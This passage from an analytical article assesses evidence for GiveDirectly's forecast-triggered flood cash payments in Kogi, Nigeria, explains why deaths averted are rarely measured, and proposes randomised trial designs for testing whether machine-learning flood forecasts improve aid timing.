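The dates also make it hard to credit the forecast. The early payments went out between 53 and 15 days before the peak, but Flood Hub forecasts only seven days ahead, so the forecasts must have been for earlier rises in the river. Those may have been dangerous too, and residents helped to spot them. But floods in Kogi follow seasonal rains that GiveDirectly calls predictable, and all 53 communities it had selected in May were flooded that year. Paying everyone on 15 September might have worked just as well.

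The claims about income and food compare recipients before and after the programme. Median weekly income rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira, and the share of people short of food fell from 97% to 7%. There was no comparison group, and several other things changed over the same period:

- GiveDirectly sent a second payment of $210 after the flood, so two-thirds of the money was ordinary recovery aid.
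- Incomes and food supplies rise and fall with the farming season, and GiveDirectly gives no dates for the two surveys.
- Prices in Nigeria were rising fast, which pushes up incomes in naira even if people can buy no more.
- Families would have recovered from the flood to some extent without help.

A comparison group would show how much of the change would have happened anyway. Suppose similar families who received nothing also began at 4,500 naira and reached 8,000. The programme would then have added 2,000 naira, or 25%, to what recipients would otherwise have earned.

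In a randomised trial in Nepal, $115 raised the share of households with an acceptable diet by 8.3 percentage points. If the effect grew in proportion to the money, $315 would raise it by about 23 points. GiveDirectly reports that food shortages in Nigeria fell by 90 points. The measures differ, and some Nigerian households may have had more than one recipient, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the improvement there had other causes.

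GiveDirectly already has the data for a rough test of whether timing mattered. It could compare the 3,250 people paid before the peak with the 1,400 paid after it, though the result would not be conclusive because the two groups lived in different places. When the charity updated its article in July 2026, it added an account of whom the programme had missed, such as people without phones, but did not compare the two groups.

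The Kogi payments were part of a $4.6 million programme that Google's charitable arm funded in Kogi and Adamawa. The International Rescue Committee (2024) announced the programme with GiveDirectly, and neither charity appears to have published an evaluation of the 2024 payments that used a comparison group.

### Why almost nobody measures lives saved

GiveDirectly says in its article on Kogi that acting before a disaster "saves lives", but it gives no figures for deaths. Almost no studies of anticipatory cash report such figures, because flood deaths are too rare for a study to measure an effect on them. The Bihar trial of flood alerts had the same problem.

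Bangladesh's 2020 floods killed 257 people out of more than 5.5 million affected, or about 47 per million. WFP's cash reached about 100,000 people, so at that rate about five of them would have died without it. Even if the cash prevented half of those deaths, it saved only two or three people.

If aid halved deaths, a trial would need about 47 deaths in its comparison group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At 47 deaths per million people, each group would need about a million people. WFP's recipients were poorer and lived closer to the river than most of the 5.5 million people. If their risk of dying was ten times higher, 100,000 people in each group would be enough, but that is still more than twice the number of people in the 9,038 households that Pople and colleagues surveyed.

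Deaths are also hard to count. A phone survey can't reach a person who lived alone and drowned, and someone who drinks dirty water and dies three weeks later may not be included in the flood's death toll. Pople and colleagues explain in the 2024 version that humanitarian agencies object on ethical grounds to using a lottery to withhold help from some people in an emergency when they could help everyone.

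Researchers therefore measure things that ought to save lives, such as evacuations and meals. If cash leads 16 more households in every 100 to evacuate adults, as in the Red Crescent study, it probably prevents some deaths in a flood that sweeps houses away, but it may prevent none in a slow flood where people can wait on the roof. The most practical way to find out whether aid prevents deaths would be to pool death records from many programmes over many years, provided agencies recorded deaths the same way for people they paid and people they didn't.

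### How to test whether a better forecast helps

Two trials in Bangladesh should help separate the effects of cash, timing and warnings. *Improved Early Action Through Precise Targeting, Timely Cash and Early Warning*, from the BRAC Institute of Governance and Development, describes one with 8,000 households, run with Oxford University and GiveDirectly. All the households get a warning. Half also get cash before the flood, a quarter get cash afterwards and a quarter get no cash. The institute lists the findings as forthcoming.

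GiveDirectly's own planned trial is larger. Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike* reports that it was due to cover over 100,000 families in 2026, using Flood Hub forecasts. Besides the warning-only and no-help groups mentioned earlier, the plan was to give one group $85 before the flood and another $85 after it. There appear to be no published results yet.

Neither design includes families paid on a fixed date or in response to a different forecast, so neither can show what the machine-learning forecast adds. A trial could test this by registering everyone before the flood season and giving every household the same sum and warnings. A lottery would decide only when each household was paid, so no one would be denied help.

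| Group | When it is paid |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning forecast | When that forecast crosses the trigger |
| Existing forecast | When GloFAS or the national forecast crosses the trigger |
| Fixed date | At the start of the usual flood season |
| After the flood | Within two weeks of the peak |

Any household still unpaid at the end of the season would get its money then. The difference between the two forecast groups would be the gain from the better forecast. Comparing them with the fixed-date group would show whether a forecast is worth using. Comparing the fixed-date group with the last group would show the value of paying before the flood.

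The main difficulty is that two decent forecasts will usually agree. If they lead to different payment dates in only one village in five, the average difference between the groups assigned to each forecast is a fifth of the effect in those villages. A trial needs 25 times as many households to detect an effect a fifth as large.

The agency could compare the two forecasts more cheaply by running both for every village and drawing lots only where they disagree. If Flood Hub forecasts a flood in a village and GloFAS doesn't, the draw would decide whether the agency pays now or waits for GloFAS to forecast one too. Researchers would then survey only those villages. The programme would have to cover five times as many villages to find enough disagreements, but the survey would stay the same size.

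Such a trial would still be large. Christian and colleagues surveyed about 6,900 households and only just detected the difference in diets between people who had been paid and those who had not. To detect a benefit half that size from a better forecast, researchers would need four times as many households, about 28,000, all in villages where the forecasts disagreed. They would also have to include years without floods, because a false alarm uses up money that a family might need more the following year. A flood may also not come when researchers expect it. Jamira, an island in the area chosen for GiveDirectly's trial, usually floods between July and September, but in 2025 the river stayed low all summer. Agencies would probably have to run the trial in several countries for several seasons, with the same payments and survey questions in each.
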